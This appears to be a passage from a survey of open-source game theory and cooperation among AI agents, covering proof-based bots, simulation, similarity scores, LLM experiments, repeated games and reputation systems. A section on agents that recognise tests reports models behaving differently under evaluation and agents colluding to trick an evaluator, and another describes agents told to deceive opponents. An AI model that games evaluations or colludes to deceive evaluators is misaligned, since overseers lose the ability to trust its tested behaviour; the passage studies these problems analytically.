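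Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but they could not prove it. The natural argument for this has a gap. In that argument, the programs should take opposite actions because they are mirror images, and DupocBot must be the one that defects because nobody can exploit it. But swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs doesn't swap them in the software that checks the proofs.

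Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, closed the gap by building a proof system in which the two actions can be swapped. They added a symbol for each action to Peano arithmetic, and an axiom that one symbol equals 0 and the other equals 1, without specifying which. Swapping the symbols turns any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length. DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot will cooperate, and CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot will defect. Swapping the symbols turns one of these statements into the other, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, contradicting both proofs. Both searches therefore fail, and each program takes its default action.

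This result holds for every *k*, but only in the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues built. With the payoffs of the pallet swap and a large *k*, the program in each row earns:

| | Against DupocBot | Against CupodBot |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | 2 | 3 |
| CupodBot | 0 | 1 |

DupocBot earns 2 more than CupodBot whether the opponent is DupocBot or CupodBot, so agents that demand proof of cooperation would outcompete agents that cooperate by default. But DupocBot is not perfectly reliable either. If it had promised to cooperate whenever its partner does, it would have broken that promise with CupodBot, which cooperates even though DupocBot fails to prove it. DupocBot can keep a promise to cooperate only if the promise is limited to cases where it finds a proof that its partner will cooperate.

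### Proving that a search has failed

Duclaux and colleagues also wrote their theory in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They designed the definitions and the statements to prove, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code in about two months. Because Lean checks the proofs, readers don't have to trust the agents, but they do have to trust ten definitions specific to the project, an existing library of logic, and Lean itself.

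The work exposed an error in the earlier paper. To protect an agent from exploitation, Critch and colleagues had described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They expected it to cooperate with a partner that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough *k*, it defects against everyone. In formal logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so a proof that the program will defect also proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", whatever the opponent does. Such a proof would therefore make the program defect, and Löb's theorem then implies that the proof exists.

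Duclaux and colleagues worked out the outcomes of 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs, including each program paired with a copy of itself. The other nine depend on an unsolved problem in logic. Sometimes a program cooperates only because its search for a proof has failed, and its partner must then prove that the search fails. For example, one program defects only if it can prove that its opponent is an exact copy of CupodBot. It cooperates with DupocBot because no such proof exists. To cooperate in return, DupocBot must prove within *k* characters that the other program's search, also limited to *k* characters, will find nothing, and nobody knows whether a proof that short exists.

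The same problem affects PrudentBot, a more selective program that Barasz and colleagues designed to earn 3 against unconditional cooperators, where FairBot earns 2. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. Critch and colleagues point out that such programs might drive unconditional cooperators out of a population, which would make it harder for unconditional defectors to survive.

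PrudentBot cooperates with its own copy and with FairBot when there is no limit on the length of proofs. Duclaux and colleagues found that with a limit, the outcome depends on the unsolved problem. If the necessary proofs don't fit within the limit, PrudentBot's extra caution makes two copies of it defect against each other.

### Simulating the other program

A program could run the other program and copy the result, instead of proving what it will do. But if both programs do this, each run starts another, and neither program finishes. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a solution, the ε-grounded Fair Bot. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates immediately. Otherwise it runs its opponent's program, with itself as the opponent, and copies what that program does.

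When two of these programs meet, each run has a probability ε of ending the chain of simulations. The chain takes 1/ε runs on average, or 20 if ε is 5 per cent. It can end only with a decision to cooperate, and every earlier run copies that decision, so both programs cooperate with probability 1.

A program that always defects can exploit this one, but only a little. The ε-grounded program cooperates with probability ε, which gives the defector 3, and otherwise defects, which gives it 1. The defector's expected payoff is

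3ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε.

It would have earned 2 by submitting the ε-grounded program too. So constant defection earns no more than that as long as 1 + 2ε ≤ 2, which means ε can be at most 1/2.

Cooperating only some of the time does not help either. A program that cooperates with probability *r* earns 1 + 2ε + *r*(1 − 2ε). When ε is below 1/2, this rises with *r* to 2 at full cooperation. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a limit of 2/3 for ε because it uses payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 0. With those payoffs, constant defection earns 1 + 3ε, compared with 3 for cooperating.

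A smaller ε leaves less for defectors to exploit but makes the chain of simulations longer. When ε is 5 per cent, a defector earns 1.10 against the ε-grounded program, which earns 0.95. At 50 per cent, the chain averages only two runs, but a defector does as well as a cooperator.

The method also assumes that a program behaves the same way in a simulation as in the actual game. The program game guarantees this because the program's input is the same in both. An agent that could recognise a test might cooperate during it and then defect. This problem becomes serious when agents have only partial knowledge of each other.

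Oesterheld also showed that programs using simulation can cooperate with programs using proofs. When DupocBot meets an ε-grounded program, the ε-grounded program cooperates if DupocBot does, either immediately or by copying it. DupocBot is in effect playing against a copy of itself, so both cooperate, again by Löb's theorem. PrudentBot and these programs also cooperate with each other, at least when proof length is unlimited, provided PrudentBot tolerates the small chance that an ε-grounded program cooperates with a defector. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them.

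This means that in an ecology of agents, developers would not have to agree on a single method, but they would still have to choose methods that recognise cooperation in programs unlike their own.

### Too many equilibria

Transparency makes mutual cooperation a possible equilibrium, along with many other outcomes. In 2010, Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved a general result of this kind, known as a folk theorem, for two players who can each make a commitment that depends on the other's. Any pair of payoffs can arise in equilibrium if it is feasible and individually rational. Feasible means that some combination of the players' actions, possibly randomized, produces it. Individually rational means that neither player gets less than it could guarantee itself.

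In the pallet swap, each firm can guarantee itself 1 by keeping its pallet, so any feasible division that gives both firms at least 1 can be an equilibrium. Suppose both firms submit the same program, which checks whether the other firm's program is identical. If it is, the program always ships when acting for A but ships only 60 per cent of the time when acting for B. If it isn't, the program keeps the pallet. A's expected payoff is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and B's is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. A firm that submits any other program gets at most 1, so A does better by accepting the unequal deal. Each firm has a reason to get its preferred program in place first, which is how commitments can become threats.

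Mutual defection is also an equilibrium. If B submits a program that always defects, A can't get a payoff above 1, whatever it submits. A world of transparent agents could therefore get stuck with nobody cooperating, even though programs such as DupocBot are available.

Duclaux and colleagues calculated all the equilibria for a set of eight programs, allowing each player to choose among them at random. The equilibria fall into three groups. In the first, both players always cooperate, and in the second, both always defect. The third contains a single equilibrium, in which both cooperate 11 times out of 18. Only DupocBot appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each player chooses it there with a probability of at least one ninth.

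They then simulated which equilibrium a population would reach if programs that earned more than average became more common. They started 1,000 populations with random mixtures of the eight programs, and all of them ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every population, usually alongside unconditional cooperators and a program that treats each opponent as that opponent would treat an unconditional cooperator. The payoffs favoured cooperation somewhat more than in the pallet swap, because a partner's cooperation was worth three times what the partner gave up, compared with twice in the swap.

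The outcome also depended on which programs were available. Duclaux and colleagues added two more, including one that cooperates with everyone except DupocBot. The share of populations that reached full cooperation fell to 97.5 per cent, and most of the others were still at full defection when the simulation ended. The program that refused to cooperate with DupocBot still cooperated with unconditional defectors, which gave them an advantage over DupocBot. Once DupocBot was rare and almost everyone else defected, it did better than the defectors only when it met another DupocBot, so it could recover only very slowly.

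## Agents that know each other only in part

A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, rather than on a short program that a partner could read. Its developer sets the weights through training and often keeps them secret. Publishing them would not help much. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* points out that feeding one network's weights into another takes too much computation, and that different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) add in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* that if two networks read each other, at least one must take in a network as large as itself, whereas successful models are usually far larger than their inputs.

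A partner can still learn something. In the pallet swap, A has four ways to find out whether B will ship:

| What A can do | What A learns | What A may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test B | How B acts on the test cases | How B acts elsewhere |
| Find out B's model family | Habits that B probably shares with similar agents | Instructions that override those habits |
| Read a simpler program to which B has handed the decision | What that program will do | Whether B's firm really runs it |
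| Receive disclosures from B's firm | The facts that the firm chooses to reveal | The facts that it leaves out |

### How much knowledge is enough

Duclaux and colleagues extended the program game to agents that know each other only in part. Each program receives a belief instead of the other program's text. The belief lists the programs that its opponent might be, with a probability for each. A transparency map determines which belief each opponent produces. If the map always identifies the opponent with certainty, this is the fully transparent game. If every opponent produces the same belief, the programs learn nothing about each other, and the game is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

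A program then needs a rule for acting on an uncertain belief. In this model, it adds up the probabilities of all the opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a set level, called its caution. Suppose A's version of DupocBot assigns a 60 per cent chance to B being a program that provably cooperates with it, and a 40 per cent chance to B always defecting. It ships its pallet if its caution is 0.5 and keeps it if its caution is 0.7. Unlike the original DupocBot, this version can lose its pallet to a defector.

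Duclaux and colleagues tried this with the same eight programs they had used to study full transparency. They measured transparency on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes. In one set of trials, programs looked alike if they behaved alike, and in another, if their code was similar.

Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. With a caution of 0.8 and signals based on behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared. The researchers also repeated their simulations of replicator dynamics, in which higher-earning programs spread through a population. Every population reached full cooperation at or above the threshold. None did below it, where most ended in mutual defection and a few at low transparency cycled endlessly.

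The threshold depended heavily on caution. At a caution of 0.5, full cooperation needed a transparency of only 0.14 with signals based on behaviour and 0.07 with signals based on code. At a caution of 1, where programs require certainty, it needed full transparency. The low figures are encouraging because the pallet swap requires only slightly better than even odds. But the payoffs again favoured cooperation more than the swap's do, and the single threshold depends on an assumption about the still-unsolved pairings. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

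How much an agent knows about its partner also matters less than whether that information would change if the partner planned to cheat. Suppose A knows only B's model family and intends to ship. B's operator can add the instruction "keep the pallet" without changing anything that A sees. A still ships, and B's firm earns 3 instead of 2, so the original plan was not an equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues proved this more generally for pure equilibria of the program game, in which neither player randomises between programs. If both players can always change their actions without changing what the other observes, these equilibria produce only the outcomes of the ordinary game, which in the swap means mutual defection.

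The trials avoided this problem by using a fixed set of programs, so nobody could add a ninth that looked like DupocBot but defected. Developers outside the trials could try to write such a program.

### Cooperating with similar agents

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues studied agents that each receive just one number, a measure of how different they are. Each principal submits a policy, a rule for turning this number into an action. In the simplest version, a policy cooperates if the number is no higher than a threshold chosen by its principal. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent.

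Suppose both firms in the pallet swap choose a threshold of 1. The gap is zero, so the number never exceeds 1, and both always ship and earn 2. Now suppose B's firm lowers its threshold to 0.9 in the hope of cheating occasionally. The gap becomes 0.1, so B ships 80 per cent of the time and A ships 90 per cent of the time. A firm in the swap gets 2 whenever the other ships, plus 1 whenever it keeps its own pallet. B's firm therefore earns

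2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2 = 2,

exactly what it earned before. If the other firm's pallet were worth 3 to it instead of 2, the same change would reduce its earnings from 3 to 2.9. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, although the swap's payoffs only just support it.

Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. But Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues showed that similarity can rule out some of the unequal deals that full transparency allows. They considered measures of difference that treat both players alike, give exact copies the lowest readings and reveal little about very different policies. Under such a measure, an equilibrium of a symmetric game like the swap gives both players the same payoff unless another equilibrium is better for both. If one firm were earning less, it could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy.

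The researchers also trained neural networks to play a more complex version of the dilemma, in which mutual cooperation scored −1 and mutual defection scored −5. The two networks took turns learning the best response to each other. From a random start, they generally ended in mutual defection, because cooperating with similar agents benefits a network only if the other network does it too. In other runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random policies. Of these 28 runs, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average score was about −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully after this initial training, but less once they began learning to respond to each other.

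This method works because a less cooperative policy raises the number the partner sees. The theory assumes this measure exists. Someone would still have to build one for real agents, and it would have to change when their behavior in the deal itself changes.

### Similarity scores for language models

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models how similar they were to the other player in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. They varied the similarity score from 0 to 100 per cent and asked for ten decisions at each level. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

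Six models always defected at a score of 0 per cent, reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80 per cent, where it did so 70 per cent of the time, but it stopped cooperating at higher scores. GPT-4o chose almost at random, and its cooperation rose only slowly with the score.

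Many models treated the score as the probability *s* that the other player would make the same choice, and usually assumed that it would otherwise defect. With the swap's payoffs, cooperation is then better when *s* is above one half, the same threshold as for a conditional promise. A few assumed that the other player would otherwise make the opposite choice. Cooperating then earns 2*s* on average and defecting earns *s* + 3(1 − *s*), so cooperation is better only when *s* is above three quarters.

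Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. According to evidential decision theory, an agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice causes, so it recommends defection, and GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason this way. The dispute doesn't affect the earlier result about thresholds, because there a principal's choice of policy changes the reading, which causes the other agent to act differently. In this experiment, the score was already fixed when the model chose.

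A score also needs to measure something relevant. The researchers told five of the models that the scores came from one of ten sources, such as moral dilemmas, personality questions or expert exam questions. The source made little difference. Two of the sources were sequences of random die rolls and coin tosses, which have no bearing on how a player will behave. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated more as these scores rose. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly ignored them, but still cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when the score was 100 per cent. A cheat that could supply a false score could easily exploit some of these models.

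Kundu and colleagues then used two methods to calculate real scores for the five models on four sets of questions. The first compared the models' answers. In the second, each model read another model's answers and reasoning and judged how similar that model was to itself, without seeing its own answers. The table shows the average payoffs when the models played with these scores, where each player gets 1 for mutual defection and 2 for mutual cooperation.

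| Questions used | Score from comparing answers | Score from the models' own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Expert exam questions | 1.02 | 1.62 |
| Puzzles in decision theory | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Personality questions | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |

The models often gave different answers to the exam questions but still judged themselves to be similar, and so cooperated much more. In another variant, where the models saw only each other's reasoning on the personality questions, the average reached 1.8. These averages measure how much the models cooperated, but not who benefited. With the swap's payoffs, the average would be exactly 1.8 if GPT-5.4 mini always defected and the other four models always cooperated, even with GPT-5.4 mini. Total earnings can therefore rise while trusting agents remain exposed to a partner that never cooperates.

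### Handing the decision to readable code

B's firm could let a short program make the shipping decision, and could show A the code. A would then need to understand perhaps a page of text, and could use a language model to interpret it. The model's interpretation would be a judgement rather than a proof, so A would have to allow for mistakes.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models read such code. They gave models 239 programs that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds in a row with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and replaced the programs' descriptive names, and 84 per cent of the time after they scrambled all names. Models made more mistakes on programs that used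 randomness. The programs were strategies from a research library, and a program written to deceive its reader could be harder to judge.

The researchers then had agents based on one model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other. They told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to deceive when it helped. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, the agents read their opponent's previous program and wrote a new one. The new programs then played ten rounds of either the repeated dilemma or the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point for a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the opponent takes one.

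The agents instructed to deceive tried to exploit others most often, and only they made much use of programs designed to mislead. Yet they did not earn much more than their opponents. All three types generally earned most against the cooperative agents, which lost only a moderate amount to the other types.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to calculate how the shares of the three types would change. In the Coin Game, the simple payoff maximisers took over from any starting mixture. In the repeated dilemma, a population of only cooperative agents was stable, but so was one of only agents with instructions to deceive. Readable code was therefore not enough to remove the deceptive type. However, the types are defined by the agents' instructions, and an agent with permission to deceive may still write a program that cooperates.

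The experiment doesn't show how much of the cooperation came from reading code. Programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the repeated dilemma, the agents moved towards simple variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move without needing to read any code. A stricter test would have agents write programs for a single swap, with no later rounds in which to retaliate.

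### Revealing facts only to some partners

B's firm may be willing to prove that its agent will ship, but only if it can do so without revealing information that A could use against it. For example, the agent's instructions might also contain the highest price the firm would pay, which would help A in the next negotiation.

When firms can prove facts about themselves, silence is often revealing. The firm with the best facts discloses them to stand out from the rest. The next best then has a reason to do the same, and eventually partners assume the worst of any firm that says nothing. But this can fail if disclosure is costly or gives partners something they can exploit.

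Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, illustrate the problem with two countries disputing territory. The first offers a division, and the second goes to war if it rejects the offer. The second country's army may be strong, but the first doubts it and offers too little. Inspectors could confirm the army's strength, but they would also learn which of two places is the country's weak point. The first country would then attack there, though it would not risk an attack while either place was equally likely to be the weak one. So a strong second country refuses inspection, and the countries fight a war that both would prefer to avoid.

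The proposed solution is a device that reveals a country's secrets only if the other side's device commits it to an agreed settlement. If the first country's device rules out an attack on the weak point, the second can safely let the inspectors in. If one party submits a different device, the others share information only with each other and punish that party. Di Giovanni and Clifton proved that such devices make every efficient outcome possible in equilibrium, provided each party expects at least what it could get while the others were punishing it. An outcome is efficient if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse.

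The theory assumes that parties can refuse to disclose but cannot lie. It also requires each device to recognise the other's commitment, which may be hard if different developers trained the agents separately. Showing the partner a program may also reveal the secrets it is meant to protect. Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest that agents could send copies of themselves into a secure box, where the copies could read each other's full code but could not act outside the box. Each copy would report only what the other side's device had agreed to release. If a copy tried to send anything else, the box would delete its contents.

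To avoid relying on exact copies, they also designed programs that simulate each other, building on Oesterheld's ε-grounded Fair Bot. Their programs cannot see how deep in the chain of simulations they are running, so they cannot treat a simulation differently from the real interaction.

### Agents that recognise a test

Tests of an agent's behaviour are good evidence only if the agent treats them like real deals. Suppose A runs B through 100 trial swaps and B ships every time. If the real swap were like the trials, A could be 95 per cent confident that B fails no more than about 3 per cent of the time. But if B can tell the trials from the real swap, its perfect score is almost no evidence of what it will do when a real pallet is at stake. Duclaux and colleagues note that an agent judged only on test cases can change its behaviour everywhere else without being detected. In their theory,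 cooperation collapses under exactly this condition.

Some current models show signs of recognising tests. Developers have reported that models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks like an evaluation. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports by OpenAI and the research organisation METR of agents that worked together in 2026 to trick an evaluator.

More tests help only if the agent sometimes mistakes a test for a real deal. Suppose B cheats whenever it thinks a deal is real, and it mistakes one test in 20 for a real deal. It passes 90 tests in a row only 1 per cent of the time. If it makes the mistake in one test in 1,000, it passes all 90 about 91 per cent of the time.

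One possible check is to hide tests among real deals, so that B has to treat both alike. Suppose one apparent deal in ten is a test, and cheating gains B's firm 1 in each real deal but costs it *V* in each test. Cheating is then profitable on average if 0.9 is greater than 0.1 × *V*, so *V* must be more than 9 to deter it. The tests would also have to look real in every detail B can check, including the partner's identity, the delivery address and the movement of money.

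It may be easier to limit what the decision-maker can see. If B's firm hands the decision to a small program that receives only the terms of the swap and the partner's program, A can test it on the same inputs. Without a clock, an internet connection or a memory of earlier runs, the program cannot distinguish a test from the real deal. A would still need proof that B's firm will run the same program that evening, and the approach works only for promises simple enough to write as code.

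For promises that need a language model's judgement, Duclaux and colleagues hope that researchers can learn enough about a network's internal workings to let partners predict its decisions. A could then examine how B decides, instead of relying only on what B does in a test. Duclaux and colleagues present this as a direction for research, not a working method.

A could also look at what B did in earlier swaps, when real pallets were at stake. B could not have recognised those swaps as tests, because they weren't, but it might still behave differently when more is at stake.

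## Repeated dealing and reputation

B's past swaps are evidence of what it will do next, and the prospect of future swaps can also give it a reason to keep its word. If A will stop shipping to B after a broken promise, B would lose those future swaps by breaking one. A can rely on this incentive without reading B's code, testing B or knowing which model it runs on. A only needs to know that B responds to payoffs and that both sides expect to deal again.

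### What the next swap is worth

Suppose that after each swap there is a probability *w* that A and B will swap again. Both follow a rule that game theorists call grim trigger: ship until the other side fails to ship, then keep the pallet in every later swap. The expected number of swaps, counting the present one, is 1/(1 − *w*). If B keeps its word, it earns 2 in each of them, for a total of

2/(1 − *w*).

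If B cheats now, it earns 3 today and 1 in each later swap:

3 + *w*/(1 − *w*).

Multiplying both totals by 1 − *w* shows that B does at least as well by keeping its word when 2 ≥ 3 − 2*w*, which means

*w* ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2.

Biologists who study cooperation use a similar rule, that the probability of meeting again must exceed the cost of helping divided by the benefit. A firm that ships gives up a pallet worth 1 to it and 2 to the other firm, so this ratio is also 1/2. The two formulas agree because shipping costs a firm 1 whatever the other firm does.

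A probability of one half is an easy condition to meet, since the firms then expect only two swaps on average, including the present one. If they care less about later earnings than present ones, *w* must be higher. Unlike the established firm's threat of a price war, A's threat to stop shipping is credible, because neither firm gains by shipping alone once both are keeping their pallets.

The same arithmetic shows how large a gain would make B break its promise. When *w* is 0.9, the firms expect nine more swaps after this one. B would lose 1 in each of them by cheating now, so it would give up 9 to gain 1. But if a single order is ten times the usual size, cheating on it gains 10, and B does better by cheating, however many ordinary orders it has honoured.

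Repetition, like readable programs, also allows many other outcomes. By the original folk theorem, which game theorists knew in the 1950s before anyone had published a proof, patient players can sustain almost any feasible division that gives each more than it could guarantee itself. Very unequal deals can therefore be equilibria, and so can permanent mutual defection.

### A known last swap

The argument fails if both firms know which swap will be the last. Suppose they have agreed on ten. In the tenth, neither has later business to lose, so both keep their pallets. Both can foresee this, so shipping in the ninth would not get either firm a shipment in the tenth, and they keep their pallets in the ninth too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier swap, back to the first.

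More swaps don't help if both firms know how many there will be and expect each other to reason this way. A principal that announces when it will retire its agent creates the same problem. An uncertain end avoids it because another swap might always follow.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

Under grim trigger, an accidental failure ends trade as permanently as a deliberate one. If each agent fails to ship by mistake in 1 per cent of swaps, two honest agents will stop trading for good after about 50 swaps on average.

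Tit-for-tat is milder. It ships in the first swap and afterwards copies whatever its partner did last time. Anatol Rapoport entered it in two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980, and it won both. But two tit-for-tat agents also cope badly with a mistake. Here A fails to ship in the second swap because of an error:

| Swap | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
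| A | Ships | Keeps (error) | Ships | Keeps | Ships |
| B | Ships | Ships | Keeps | Ships | Keeps |

Each agent is now punishing the other for its last punishment. They take turns earning 3 and 0, an average of 1.5 instead of 2. Only another mistake can end the pattern, and that mistake is as likely to leave both agents keeping their pallets as to get both shipping again. In the long run, all four outcomes of a swap become equally common, so the average stays at (2 + 0 + 3 + 1)/4 = 1.5, however rare the mistakes are.

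Generous tit-for-tat repairs this by forgiving some failures. After its partner keeps a pallet, it ships anyway with probability *g*. When two such agents meet, a mistake leads to (1 − *g*)/*g* retaliations on average, or two if *g* is one third. The cost is a weaker deterrent. B gains 1 by cheating, and it loses A's next shipment, worth 2, only if there is another swap and A does not forgive. Cheating therefore brings B no gain as long as

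2*w*(1 − *g*) ≥ 1.

A can forgive up to 44 per cent of failures when *w* is 0.9, but none when *w* is 0.5. Forgiveness reduces A's payoff if B never ships, whether from bad faith or because it can't. A then earns 1 − *g* per swap and B earns 1 + 2*g*.

A more lenient rule, tit for two tats, retaliates only after two failures in a row. It would have won Axelrod's first tournament, but it did much worse in the second, against more aggressive programs. An agent that cheats in every other swap never triggers retaliation and averages 2.5 per swap, while its lenient partner averages 1.

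Another repair, contrite tit-for-tat, depends on who was at fault. If A knows that it failed first, it can accept B's retaliation and keep shipping, so that B ships again in the following swap and the dispute ends after a single retaliation. Both sides must agree on what happened, so the rule wouldn't help if A had shipped and the carrier had lost the pallet.

Mistakes also matter when language models write the strategies. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), four models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a 1,000-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Populations of 12 agents then evolved, with higher earners more likely to spread, until one attitude took over. The table shows how often the aggressive agents took over, averaged over the four models and three styles of prompt.

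| Aggressive agents at the start | Expected by chance | No errors | 10% of moves reversed by error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | 33% | 12.9% | 28.8% |
| 8 of 12 | 67% | 41.8% | 64.5% |

Selection worked strongly against the aggressive agents when there were no errors, but with errors they took over almost as often as they would have by chance. An error rate of 10 per cent is high for a simple order, but not for a long task with many steps that could go wrong.

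### Should refusing a cheat count against you?

In a large ecology, A and B may never meet again. B then loses nothing if A stops dealing with it, but it may lose business from others that learn how it treated A. Theorists usually study this effect, called indirect reciprocity, with a donation game, in which a donor can give a recipient a benefit *b* at a smaller cost *c* to itself. The pallet swap amounts to two such donations at once, each with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2.

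In 1998, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed a simple form of reputation called the image score. An agent's score rises when it helps and falls when it refuses, and donors help only recipients whose score is high enough. According to Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, agents that never help anyone cannot profit if *qb* > *c*. Here *q* is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's score, and it takes the place of the probability of meeting again. With the swap's numbers, *q* must be above one half.

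Suppose B has cheated several partners and A, which has a good record, refuses to help it. Under image scoring, A's score falls just as it would if A had refused an honest agent. Later donors may then refuse to help A, even though the system depends on agents refusing cheats. A would be safer helping everyone, including cheats.

An agent that helps others but leaves them to punish cheats is a second-order free rider. While there are no cheats, it earns the same as an agent that follows the scoring rule, so nothing stops such free riders from becoming common. Once they are common, cheats can enter and get help from many of them.

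Standing rules deal with this by distinguishing justified refusals from unjustified ones. If agent A refuses to help agent B, A keeps its good reputation as long as B had a bad one. A saves the effort of helping B without losing any later help, so it does better than an agent that helps everybody.

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa looked for all the rules that could keep cooperation stable when reputations are either good or bad. A rule of this kind can consider what the donor did, the donor's own reputation and the recipient's reputation. That makes eight situations to judge, and so 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Eight of them, known as the "leading eight", support stable cooperation. They agree on five of the eight verdicts:

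| Donor's reputation | Recipient's reputation | Verdict if the donor helps | Verdict if the donor refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Depends on the rule | Good |
| Bad | Bad | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule |

There are eight versions because each of the three open verdicts can go either way. In all eight, an agent such as A keeps its good reputation when it refuses to help a cheat, and a cheat can recover its reputation by helping an agent in good standing. Like image scoring, all eight assume that an agent cannot escape a bad record by taking a new name.

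The rule seems to be stricter for groups. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) studies games in which one decision affects several recipients. In every stable cooperative arrangement it identifies, agents help if everyone in the group has a good reputation and stop if even one member has a bad one.

### When observers disagree

Standing rules depend on observers agreeing about who is already in bad standing. Suppose A saw B cheat but a third agent, C, did not. C still thinks B is in good standing, so when A refuses B, C lowers A's standing. C later refuses A, and observers who still think well of A lower C's standing, so one missed observation has damaged the reputations of two honest agents.

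The damage can spread through a whole population. Under stern judging, one of the leading eight, observers approve of helping good agents and refusing bad ones, and disapprove of everything else. Suppose all observers start with the same opinions, see every dealing, and each independently misjudge 1 per cent of dealings. Two observers who disagree about a recipient will usually disagree about the donor too, whatever the donor did, and this affects how they judge the next agent to deal with that donor. By the time each agent has acted as donor 25 times, any two observers agree on only about 68 per cent of reputations. Agreement eventually falls to 50 per cent, the level expected by chance.

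Image scoring avoids this problem because its verdict depends only on what the donor did. Under the same assumptions, two observers would go on agreeing about 98 per cent of the time. Standing rules use extra information to treat agents that punish cheats fairly, but that information also makes the rules fragile.

A single public record would solve this for software agents only if they all interpreted it the same way and judged well. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* finds that current models tend to judge too leniently to reliably prevent exploitation in the long run.

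### An experiment with gossip

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested whether language-model agents could build reputations by talking about each other. Nine agents played a donation game in which helping cost the donor 1 and gave the recipient 5. Each pair met once, for 36 dealings in total, so no agent could repay or punish a partner directly. Only the two agents involved saw what the donor did. The recipient then posted a message about the donor to a public log, choosing a tone from praise to harsh criticism, and was free to lie.

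The prompts told every agent to maximise its own long-term earnings. In the baseline, the same agents played without any messages. Zhu and colleagues also varied whether the agents thought that the game would continue indefinitely or knew when it would end. These are the percentages of dealings in which the donor helped, averaged over five runs:

| Model | No gossip, no known end | Gossip, no known end | Gossip, known end |
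|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0 | 73 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0 | 94 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 99 | 96 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 0 |

Most of these results match the theory. Zhu and colleagues proved that without gossip, or with a known end, the only subgame perfect equilibrium is for everyone to refuse to help. With gossip and no known end, cooperation becomes an equilibrium if agents value the next round at least *c*/*b* (here 0.2) times as much as the present one. When the prompt set the relative value of the next round at 0.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner never helped, and at 0.5 it helped 80 per cent of the time. GPT-4o mini helped in nearly every dealing at both values, so its cooperation is poor evidence that reputation influenced it.

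The prompts made the task easier than it might be in practice. They reminded donors that the recipient's message would stay visible to all future agents and explained how to look for an equilibrium. Removing that explanation made little difference for most models, but Kimi-K2's rate fell to 46 per cent and Llama's to 58 per cent.

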